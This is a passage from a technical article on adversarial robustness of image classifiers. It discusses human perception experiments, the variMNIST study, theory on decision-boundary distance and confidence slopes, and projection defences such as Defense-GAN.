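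The pixels also don't determine a gender label in CelebA. The label belongs to a photograph of a particular celebrity, and a man and a woman can look alike at 64 by 64 pixels. A generated face doesn't show any particular person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that it is philosophically difficult to define the real class of an image that isn't a picture of a real object. The paper keeps the human label of the original photograph and assumes that a small change can't alter it. A close pair of generated faces has no original photograph, so one can only ask how the faces look to people.

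### Whether small changes also move people

The inequality is useful only if people's answers change little between the two images. Several experiments have measured how much small image changes affect human judgement, though they started from photographs rather than close pairs.

Elsayed and colleagues made pixel changes of up to 32 grey levels that fooled ten ImageNet classifiers at once. They put a blurring layer in front of each classifier to imitate the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the experimenters turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upside-down pattern was equally strong but changed the predictions of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

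Most participants were tested on more than one pair of classes. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial pattern than with the upside-down one in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and class pair. In another condition, neither option was correct. For example, participants had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to see. But with unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class.

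In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used a design better suited to nearly identical pairs. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. In one experiment with 389 people, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They used the same pair to ask which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the sharper picture couldn't explain the answers.

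With changes of at most 2 grey levels, people chose the version that the classifiers favoured in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the changes chose that version in 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the size of the change but stayed small, averaging 5 to 7 percentage points above chance over sizes from 2 to 16 grey levels. When people named single images, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels.

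The typical difference in the CelebA pairs was 1.8 grey levels, similar to the smallest change in this experiment. This suggests that people would give similar answers for the two faces, but it isn't direct evidence. People may be more sensitive to a change in facial hair than to a pixel pattern of the same size.

Larger changes to an image can often make people choose a different category. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using classifiers with and without adversarial training. People saw each result for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. At an L2 distance of 30, changes computed from an adversarially trained classifier moved about 90% of answers away from the original category, while changes of the same size computed from an ordinary classifier had little effect. When the changes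 targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

An L2 distance of 30 over 150,528 pixel values averages about 20 grey levels per value if the values run from 0 to 1, which is eleven times the typical difference in the CelebA pairs. Gaziv and colleagues still regard it as small because random changes of that size don't alter people's answers. Their experiment is a reason not to assume that the correct label stays the same for every image within a fixed distance. If most people now see a cat, a classifier that also switches to "cat" has made no mistake. The experiment also means that when an adversarially trained classifier switches labels, the switch is more likely to match a change that people see.

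The answer options given to raters can also affect the result. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to people guessing from superficial features such as colour and choosing from a short list of options. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. A forced choice between "male" and "female" has a similar weakness, because raters must choose one even if the image is damaged or shows no real face.

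Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for single images that two classifiers label differently, for example as a "3" and a "7". At least one of the classifiers must be wrong about such an image, whatever people see in it. The same reasoning applies to a close pair, where one classifier gives different labels to two nearly identical images.

Thirty people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so a person could report two digits in an image or none. The images that two ordinary classifiers labeled differently were often meaningless to people, which counts against both classifiers. Golan and colleagues had adjusted every classifier's confidence beforehand to fit ordinary test digits, but this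 didn't prevent confident contradictions on unusual images.

### The variMNIST study

Those experiments looked for images on which people and classifiers disagree, or on which one classifier disagrees with another. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (ICML 2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues asked whether people also disagree with each other about images at a classifier's decision boundary. They trained a diffusion model on MNIST and guided it with five digit classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a vision transformer.

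Half of the images came from "uncertainty guidance", which pushes one classifier towards equal probabilities for two digits, such as "3" and "7". Wei and colleagues kept these images only if both digits had a probability above 40%. The other half came from "controversial guidance", which pushes one classifier towards "3" and another towards "7". They kept these only if each classifier gave its own target digit a probability above 90%.

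Many boundary images are just smudges, so Wei and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which they asked 276 participants whether each image was a digit at all. They then trained a network to predict these answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ones. They used the network both to steer the diffusion model and to reject images that scored below 0.5.

In the main experiment, 400 people each labelled 500 images as a digit from 0 to 9, with no time limit. Ten of the 500 were ordinary MNIST digits, and Wei and colleagues excluded the 154 people who got fewer than 70% of those right. That left 246 participants, 116,715 trials and 19,943 images, which form the variMNIST dataset.

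They sorted the images by the shares of participants, $p_1$ and $p_2$, who chose the two target digits:

- **Success:** $p_1 + p_2$ is at least 80% and the smaller share is at least 10%.
- **Bias:** $p_1 + p_2$ is at least 80%, but the smaller share is below 10%.
- **Failure:** $p_1 + p_2$ is below 80%.

The success and bias categories together made up nearly 80% of the images. In the bias images, people largely agree on one digit while at least one classifier is undecided or confidently chooses another, so these images show classifier errors rather than ambiguity.

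The success criterion is lenient. Each image got only about six answers, so a single dissenting answer is already about 17%. If everyone saw a "3" but pressed "7" by mistake 5% of the time, 26% of such images would get at least one "7" in six answers and count as successes. Some of the disagreement is probably genuine, because people took longer over images on which answers varied more (a rank correlation of 0.55), and success rates were higher for easily confused digits. They exceeded 35% for pairs such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, and were below 3% for 1 and 8 or 7 and 8.

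The result also depended on the classifier. With controversial guidance, people chose the digit that the guidance pushed a classifier towards nearly 60% of the time for the two best convolutional networks, but about 20% for logistic regression. An image's position at the boundary of a poor classifier is therefore weak evidence that people find it ambiguous.

Wei and colleagues then compared uncertainty in classifiers and people by measuring entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one digit and highest when it is spread evenly. For VGG, one of the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between its entropy and that of the human answers was 0.08 before further training. They fine-tuned the network on equal parts of ordinary MNIST and variMNIST with the human answers as labels, holding back a fifth of the data for validation, and the correlation rose to 0.74. The fine-tuned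 networks also predicted individual human answers on variMNIST about 20 percentage points more accurately, with no significant loss on ordinary digits.

The starting value of 0.08 doesn't describe VGG's behaviour on ordinary digits, because the selection favoured images that left classifiers undecided or contradicting each other. But the increase shows that a few answers per image are enough for a network to learn which images people disagree about.

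The rank correlation doesn't show that the fine-tuned network would pass a test on close pairs. It compares only the order of the images, so it can be high even if the network is far too confident about all of them. Entropy also doesn't depend on which class gets the probability. An output of 99% "male" has the same entropy as one of 99% "female", so a confident flip between two nearly identical images wouldn't show up in this measure.

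Some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each of 18 new participants and generated images on which two people's networks predicted different digits. The share of images on which the two people chose different target digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first round. But among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit predicted for them rose by about 12 points. An even split can therefore mean that everyone hesitates, or that half the people clearly see one digit and half clearly see the other.

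Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to faces in a follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*. They generated faces with expressions between two of six emotions, such as fear and surprise. Participants saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the six emotions. The 66 of 100 participants who passed the attention check completed 22,450 trials on 1,678 images, or about 13 answers per image.

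The criteria required a larger minority, with success defined as more than 25% of answers for each target emotion and more than 60% for the two together, so one dissenter out of 13 was not enough. Success and bias together again made up nearly 80% of outcomes. Fine-tuning the expression classifier DAN raised the rank correlation between model and human entropy from 0.26 to 0.85. So faces at a classifier's boundary can be ambiguous to people too, which is a good reason to expect that many CelebA pairs are ambiguous. But this study, like the digit study, collected answers to single images, and neither measured how much answers change between two nearly identical images.

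### Close pairs as counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a small, meaningful change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A slightly higher income might have turned a loan refusal into an approval, and a trace of beard might change a face's label from "female" to "male". If two nearly identical images differ by such a change, the different labels may not be an error, because the change should alter the label.

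The CelebA pairs give this reading some support, because some of them differ in facial hair, which a gender classifier can reasonably use. The methods also overlap, since Wei and colleagues took the idea of using a diffusion model to keep their images natural partly from research on counterfactual explanations.

A change in the classifier's output is mostly justified when people's answers move in the same direction and by a similar amount. For example, a visible beard might move people from 12% "male" to 90% while the classifier goes from 1% to 99%. If a faint shadow on the upper lip moves people only from 47% to 55% and the classifier makes the same jump as before, the classifier has moved in the right direction but too far. The shadow is some evidence that the face is a man's, so a good classifier would raise its probability of "male" by a few points.

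A close pair can also explain a decision without justifying it. Suppose that widening the eyes is enough to turn a confident "male" into a confident "female", while people's answers stay the same. The pair then shows that the classifier relies on how wide the eyes are, and that it does so too heavily. Human ratings are needed to decide whether a pair shows an error, but not whether it is a good explanation.

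### A procedure for rating close pairs

A study of close pairs can combine the best parts of these designs. It should begin with a random sample of the valid pairs, including those whose labels didn't flip, because picking only the most striking pairs would exaggerate the error rate. It also needs a control set of pairs that are equally far apart but were found without using the classifier.

Each rater should see only one image of a pair, since people who notice that two faces are nearly identical will tend to give consistent answers. There should be no time limit. The first question is whether the image shows a convincing face, as in the preliminary experiment for variMNIST. The main question is "How likely is it that people would describe this face as a man's?", with answers from 0% to 100%. It asks about appearance because there is no real person whose gender could be checked.

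A scale is also better than a forced choice because it shows how much raters' opinions change between the two images. If every rater finds the first face 52% male and the second 48% male, a forced choice would make them all answer "male" for the first and "female" for the second. They would seem to make the same jump as the classifier, although their opinion had moved by only four percentage points. Showing some images twice to the same rater also helps separate personal hesitation from stable disagreement between raters.

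Fifty raters per image is reasonable. Even if every answer were either 0% or 100%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two images would be at most about 20 points, which is small next to a jump of 98 points. With six raters it would be about 57 points, too wide to judge a single pair. A sample of 100 pairs needs 10,000 ratings, less than a tenth as many as in variMNIST, and would give the average human shift to within about 2 points if the answers were independent. The two boundary studies excluded 34% and 39% of their participants for failing attention checks, so getting 50 raters takes about 80 recruits.

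A pair's score, the excess jump, is the classifier's change in probability minus the raters' average change in the same direction. The gap between the classifier's probability and the raters' average for each image shows where the classifier is wrong. The ratings below are invented to show how the scores work. In this example, the classifier gives the first image a 99% probability of "male" and the second 1%.

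| Raters' average for "male" (first / second) | Excess jump | Gap on each image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 93% | 96 points | 4 / 92 | wrong label on the second image |
| 55% / 47% | 90 points | 44 / 46 | unjustified certainty on both images |
| 90% / 12% | 20 points | 9 / 11 | mostly justified, a counterfactual explanation |

Pairs in which most raters don't see a convincing face are generator failures and belong in a separate count. An image counts as mislabelled only if the raters' average and the classifier's output are on opposite sides of 50%, and the raters' average is further from 50% than the margin of error, which is about 14 points for a single image with 50 raters. The face rated 47% therefore doesn't count as a labelling error whichever label the classifier gives it, but if the classifier is 99% confident in either label, its output still differs from the raters'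 average by at least 46 points. The ratings can also serve as soft labels for testing a retrained classifier, provided that none of the rated images were used to train it.

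## Why confidence jumps between nearly identical images

If a classifier gives both of its labels to images that a generator can produce, some nearly identical images from that generator must get different labels. Moving gradually from the latent code of a face labeled "male" to the latent code of one labeled "female" changes the face continuously. The generator can produce every image along the way, and the label must change at least once. Faces on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. Even a perfect classifier has a decision boundary, though Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, found that more accurate convolutional networks had smaller ones.

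Different labels for two nearly identical images therefore need no special explanation. It is less obvious how close the decision boundary comes to typical images and why the confidence changes so much across it.

### How near the boundary must come

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that typical images can't all be far from the boundary. They assume that a generator $g$ makes the data from codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. They also assume that $g$ is smooth, so that a small change to the code makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, two images are never more than $L$ times as far apart as their codes. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal number is at most $t$. For any classifier with $K$ classes, the share of images that have a differently labelled image in the range within distance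 $\eta$ is at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\Phi\big(a_i + \eta/L\big) - \Phi(a_i)\Big), \qquad a_i = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of images outside class } i)$$

If the two classes are equally common, this is $2\Phi(\eta/L) - 1$, so half of all images have a differently labelled image within $0.67L$, and 95% have one within $2L$.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a fact about the normal distribution. Among sets of codes with the same probability, a half-space (all codes on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when each set expands to include every code within distance $t$ of it. Fawzi and colleagues apply this to the set of codes outside class $i$, which gains the codes inside class $i$ that lie within $t$ of another class. Adding up the gains over all classes gives a minimum share of codes near the boundary, and the smoothness assumption turns the distance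 between codes into a distance between images. A classifier whose boundary is flat in latent space comes closest to this minimum.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of latent dimensions, $d$, and half of the codes lie within 0.67 of the boundary however large $d$ is. But a typical code has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 10 when $d = 100$. If the generator roughly preserves lengths, the boundary gets closer to typical images, relative to their size, as $d$ grows.

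Fawzi and colleagues trained a GAN with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the distance within which the classifier's label changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of an image vector.

| Dataset and classifier | Theoretical limit | Measured, within the range | Measured, any pixel change |
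|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Among images the generator can produce, these networks' decision boundaries are 12 to 21 times closer than the theorem requires. Part of this gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Fawzi and colleagues also measured distances between the generator's input codes, which doesn't require that estimate, and found a gap of about 2 to 6 times.

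The theorem covers every change of label, including correct ones, so it also applies to a perfect classifier and to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and argue that if people can't be fooled by small changes, then a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions can't be a good model of natural images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, questioned the assumption that one smooth generator makes all the classes. They used conditional generators, which in effect have a separate generator for each class. No path of codes then has to lead from a cat to a dog, and a classifier could in principle give one label to everything each generator makes. They also counted only errors, not every change of label. Suppose a classifier has error rate $R_i$ on class $i$, which makes up a share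 $p_i$ of the data and has smoothness constant $L_i$. The share of images with an error within distance $\varepsilon$ is then at least

$$\sum_i p_i\, \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(R_i) + \varepsilon/L_i\big) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the small probability that the smoothness condition fails. With an error rate of 5% in every class and $\varepsilon/L_i = 1$, at least 26% of images have an error nearby. With an error rate of zero, the formula gives no limit at all.

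Zhang and colleagues estimated the constants for generated MNIST digits and for generated images of ten ImageNet classes, then trained robust classifiers on the same images. At an L2 distance of 2, their formula gave an upper limit on accuracy under attack of 97.8% for the digits and 81.8% for the ImageNet classes. The best classifiers they trained reached 83.5% and 49.1%. Their sampling method underestimates $L_i$, so the true limits are even higher. The researchers conclude that the earlier claims of inevitability don't apply to real images.

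An upper limit doesn't guarantee that any classifier can reach it, and these images were also generated. But when Zhang and colleagues searched only within the range, the trained classifiers came much closer to the limit, which suggests that much higher robustness is attainable. (Their search may have missed some errors, which would make the classifiers look better than they are.)

The CelebA experiment fits the assumptions of Fawzi and colleagues better in one respect, because a single generator made all the faces and so a boundary had to run through its range. But the experiment didn't depend on the boundary being near typical faces, because the pair search varies both images and can find a pair wherever the boundary is.

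### Separating steepness from the boundary

A pair of images with "male" probabilities of 6% and 94% would have a KL divergence of 2.42, close to the CelebA average. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference $d$ between the classifier's two logits. They are −2.75 for the first image and 2.75 for the second, a change of 5.5. If the L2 distance between the images is 1.57, the nominal limit in the CelebA experiment, the log-odds change by 3.5 per unit of distance.

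Two unrelated faces whose colour values typically differ by 0.5 are about 55 apart. If the classifier gives them 1% and 99%, and its log-odds change evenly between them, the slope is only 0.17 per unit. At that slope, moving a distance of 1.57 through the midpoint would change the probability from about 47% to 53%. The slope between the close pair is 21 times as steep.

That comparison exaggerates the anomaly. Two unrelated faces differ mostly in lighting, background and pose, which should not affect a gender classifier's scores. The scores should change faster along the few directions that matter, and the pair search looks for those directions. Even so, a jump of 88 percentage points is far too large if people's answers barely change.

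Steepness can also vary without moving the boundary. Dividing all logits by 5 would leave every label unchanged, but the pair's scores would go from 6% and 94% to 37% and 63%. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate classifiers, adjusts confidence in this way. Explaining where the boundary lies therefore doesn't fully explain the jump.

### One-hot labels and gaps in the training data

With two classes and one-hot labels, the cross-entropy loss on an image is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. This loss keeps falling as $m$ grows. Once a network labels every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number greater than one therefore lowers the loss on every image, so no finite scale for the logits minimizes the loss.

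The score rises more slowly as training continues. In a model with a single adjustable score $m$, each training step raises $m$ by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$. The score therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 to it.

Contradictory labels on faces the network can't distinguish would limit its confidence. If 10% of those faces had the opposite label, the loss would be lowest at 90% confidence, a log-odds of 2.2. But a network that can distinguish every training photograph can fit each label separately, including the labels of ambiguous faces.

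Consistent with this, Burfitt and colleagues found that when they trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss, more and more inputs away from the boundary had loss gradients close to zero, many of which the computer rounded to exactly zero. They attribute this to outputs that have almost fully converged in those regions. These small gradients don't prove that the logits are flat there, because the loss gradient includes a factor of one minus the confidence. At 99.9999% confidence, the gradient is tiny even if the logits are changing fast.

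One-hot labels apply within the generator's range as much as outside it, because the generator imitates the photographs the classifier learns from. But they mainly affect the scores at the training images. A classifier can be 99% confident in its labels for images of a man and a woman that are 55 apart, and its scores can still change gradually between them. The labels also don't determine confidence on their own. Adversarial training normally keeps one-hot labels, yet Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident.

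A classifier's confidence can change sharply between the classes because few training images lie there. Suppose faces vary along a single line, with women's faces below −5, men's faces above 5 and no training images in between. A classifier whose log-odds for "man" rise by 1 per unit and cross zero at the midpoint labels every training image correctly, with at least 99.3% confidence. A second classifier, whose log-odds rise by 10 per unit and cross zero at 3, also labels every training image correctly. The probability of "man" rises from 1% to 99% over 9.2 units in the first classifier and over 0.92 units in the second. The second has lower cross-entropy, even though its boundary is ten times as steep and 3 units away from the midpoint.

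This cause also applies within the range. A generator can blend features that rarely occur together in photographs, and the CelebA search found many such faces. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned digit classifiers on variMNIST, the classifiers' uncertainty matched human disagreement much more closely. The fine-tuning both added boundary images and replaced one-hot labels with human answers, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

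### Confidence at a point and slope around it

A classifier's 99% confidence in a label doesn't guarantee that it is far from switching to another, as Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. For any margin between the two logits, any small positive loss and any slope, however large, there is a classifier that exceeds the margin and stays below the loss at some point $x_0$, while its logits change faster than that slope nearby.

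The proof constructs one. Let $u$ be a direction of length one, set the second logit to zero everywhere, and let the first be

$$f_1(x) = A - n\,\langle x - x_0,\, u\rangle$$

The last factor is the distance moved from $x_0$ along $u$. At $x_0$ the margin is $A$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-A})$ for any $n$. Moving along $u$ changes the first logit by $n$ per unit. With $A = 5$ and $n = 100$, the classifier is 99.3% confident at $x_0$. The image reaches the classifier's boundary after 0.05 units, and after 0.1 units the classifier is 99.3% confident in the other class.

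The theorem uses a linear classifier built for the purpose, so it shows only that a confident classifier can still have a steep slope. It doesn't explain why training would produce one. The same construction works if $x$ is a latent code, so high confidence doesn't rule out a steep slope within the generator's range either.

Asante and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from trained networks. To save time, they applied PGD to only part of each training batch. They chose the images by measuring how much the logits changed between an image and a flipped, shifted or partly erased copy, divided by the pixel distance between the two. On CIFAR-10, with PGD on a fifth of each batch, choosing by this measure gave 38.5% accuracy under attack. Choosing by logit margin gave 31.9%, no better than the 32.0% from choosing at random. So measuring change around an image helped to find the images for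 which adversarial training was most useful, while the margin at the image didn't.

### Confident regions outside the range

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for ordinary adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If this set spreads through nearly all directions of pixel space, any image is likely to be close to it.

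To sample the region, they start from random static and change the pixels to raise the probability of the class, keeping each value between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how the samples spread. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

One measure of dimension is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours.

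On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values, the participation ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for real images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the real images. The paper's main comparison, 3,060 with 20, mixes the two measures, but the gap is large on either one. On ImageNet, the participation ratio for a standard ResNet-50 exceeded 130,000, for images with 150,528 colour values.

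A simplified model connects this spread to distance. Salvatore and colleagues treat the confident region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of $D$ pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each direction in which the region has no extent adds a sixth, the variance of the difference between two random pixel values. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The model explains only part of the vulnerability, because the usual CIFAR-10 attack, which changes each value by at most 8 grey levels, covers a squared distance of just 3.

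They then tested 18 networks with different levels of robustness. The more accurate a network was under attack, the lower the dimension of its confident regions and the further those regions lay from random static. Starting from real images instead of static gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ordering. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, the regions for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 80 to 140, and samples from them looked like those animals. Nearly all samples from less robust networks looked like static.

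The method makes the correlation look like a stronger explanation than it is. Because a network's output varies continuously, the set of inputs with more than 90% confidence always has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. The participation ratio measures how evenly samples spread, not how much of the space the region fills, and ten such regions can't each fill most of it. The measurements of spread and distance also depend on each other. If a network reaches 90% after a tiny change to random static, the resulting samples are still almost identical to the static, so they keep its even spread. 90% is also a harder target for a robust network that is usually only 60% to 70% confident.

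The results show that a standard network gives high confidence to a huge variety of images that no person would recognise. This explains pixel attacks better than it explains close pairs from a generative model, because a face generator, for instance, can produce almost none of these images.

Fawzi and colleagues found that, for two standard CIFAR-10 networks, the nearest label change was 21 and 30 times closer when any pixel change was allowed than when the search stayed within the generator's range. Adversarial training moved the boundary ten times further away for arbitrary pixel changes but only 1.4 times further within the range. Whatever makes pixel attacks so easy therefore lies mostly outside the range. However, these distances don't show how steeply confidence changes at the boundary.

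### Ducks, rabbits and people

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared how sharply people and classifiers switch between two categories. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns a text prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses that to guide the picture. They mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

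$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{duck}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

They generated 300 images, with ten random starts for each combination of five values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the embedding shapes the picture.

Nineteen people saw every image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same images. ImageNet has two duck classes and three rabbit or hare classes, so Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each group and rescaled the two averages to add up to one. From these they drew a random "duck" or "rabbit" answer for each image and repeated this 19 times, to create as many simulated participants as there were people. They fitted the same S-shaped curve to each person's and each simulated participant's answers:

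$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \lambda + \frac{1-2\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha - \alpha_0)}}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely, $\beta$ sets the steepness, and $\lambda$ allows for occasional wrong answers even on clear images. The slope at $\alpha_0$ is $(1-2\lambda)\beta/4$.

People switched from duck to rabbit close to the middle, at mixtures between 0.47 and 0.49. All the classifiers switched earlier, calling images rabbits while the mixture was still mostly duck. Seven switched between 0.38 and 0.46. The switch point for AlexNet, the oldest of the eight, rose from 0.36 at the weakest guidance to 0.46 at the strongest. On 120 pure duck and rabbit images, seven classifiers made no mistakes and AlexNet made one, so the earlier switch doesn't come from a general failure to recognise generated animals.

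Apart from AlexNet, every classifier had a steeper average slope than people at every guidance setting:

| Guidance scale | People | Average of the other seven classifiers | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 12.5 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The seven were 16% to 35% steeper than people on average. The paper's text describes AlexNet as well below people at guidance scales from 7.5 to 15, but its own figures show this only at 12.5 and 15, and to a lesser degree at 2.5. Many of the reported confidence intervals for the slopes don't contain their own slope estimates, so the small differences are weak evidence.

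Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 different people, using elephants and rabbits as the categories. The classifiers' switching points were closer to the middle, and AlexNet's shifted towards elephants instead of rabbits. Classifiers again had steeper slopes than people in most comparisons, but at the strongest guidance five of the eight had gentler slopes. Whether classifiers have steeper slopes than people therefore depends on the categories and on how the images were made.

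Averaging could hide much sharper jumps, because each point on a curve combines ten images with different random starts. If a classifier jumped from 1% to 99% within each series of images, but at a different mixture each time, the combined curve would still rise gently. Rescaling discards the other 995 classes, so a classifier that gives 0.3% to the average rabbit class and 0.03% to the average duck class counts as 91% "rabbit", although it is confident in neither. People may have gentler curves partly because they get tired or answer inconsistently, as Hu and colleagues point out.

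ImageNet classifiers train on few if any pictures halfway between a duck and a rabbit, and a generator can produce all of these images. But the lack of intermediate training images evidently doesn't make classifiers' confidence change vastly more abruptly than people's judgments along every path between two classes.

Unlike this experiment, the pair search looks for the largest change in output it can find within a short distance. The jump of 5.5 in log-odds therefore describes some of the steepest places in the range, not a typical crossing of the boundary. One could measure typical crossings by drawing random pairs of codes with opposite labels, moving from one to the other and recording the slope where the label changes. If the usual slope for the CelebA classifier were 0.5 per unit, a distance of 1.57 would take the probability only from about 40% to 60%, and the confident jumps would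 be exceptions. If the usual slope were close to 3.5, the classifier would be too abrupt along most of its boundary.

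## Projecting inputs onto the generator's range

Researchers first tried to fix the problem with a projection filter, which changes the classifier's input but not the classifier itself. Jalal and colleagues called their version Invert-and-Classify. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) describes nearly the same method.

Invert-and-Classify handles an image $x$ in four steps:

1. Draw a random latent code from a normal distribution.
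2. Adjust the code by gradient descent to reduce $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$, typically for more than 2,000 steps. Call the final code $z^*$.
3. Reject $x$ if $G(z^*)$ is at a distance of $\eta$ or more from it.
4. Otherwise, classify $G(z^*)$.

The squared distance has many local minima, so a single descent can end at a poor match. Defense-GAN therefore starts from 10 random codes, takes 200 steps from each and keeps the closest image. Samangouei and colleagues found that the number of starts mattered a lot. Taking more steps improved accuracy on ordinary digits, but too many lowered it on attacked ones because the reconstruction began to reproduce the adversarial pattern.

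### Why projection should undo pixel attacks

The best evidence for the idea comes from measurements of where ordinary adversarial examples lie. Suppose an attack moves an image by a distance $\|\delta\|$ at an angle $\theta$ to the data manifold. If the manifold is roughly flat there, projection removes the perpendicular part of the change, $\|\delta\|\sin\theta$, and leaves the part along the manifold, $\|\delta\|\cos\theta$. If $\theta$ is a right angle, projection restores the original image.

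Stutz and colleagues tested this on FONTS, their set of computer-generated letters, whose manifold is known exactly. They ran PGD with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, then searched for the nearest letter on the manifold by adjusting position, shear, size and rotation. For 4,377 adversarial examples, the nearest letter was almost always the original test image. On EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, they used the flat approximation from 50 neighbouring images. There too, the adversarial examples' distance from the manifold was about equal to the full length of the change.

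They also give a theoretical reason. After successful training, the expected loss $g$ is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near a typical image $x$. For another image $x'$ on the manifold near $x$, then, $g(x') - g(x) = 0$. By the mean value theorem, this difference equals the gradient of $g$ somewhere between the two images, multiplied by $x' - x$. As $x'$ approaches $x$, the gradient at $x$ must therefore be perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold by the shortest route.

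The right angle is not very surprising, however, because almost any change that isn't deliberately aimed along the manifold will leave it steeply. For a random change to a 784-pixel image, the component perpendicular to any given 50-dimensional flat surface is about 97% as long as the change itself. The steep angle still helps the filter, which should remove random noise as well as attacks.

A more serious limitation of the FONTS measurement is that the search kept the letter and typeface fixed at their correct values, so it could not end at a different letter. A real filter has no correct label to hold fixed. The theoretical argument also assumes that the loss is constant along the manifold, which is false wherever the classifier's output changes steeply between two close images in the generator's range.

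### Results against pixel attacks

In the 2017 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues tested the filter on the CelebA gender classifier. They computed the attacks against the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the filter would. In this experiment, a change of 0.05 is about 6 grey levels. The Carlini-Wagner attacks search for the smallest change that works, under three measures of size.

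| Input | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 97% | 84% |
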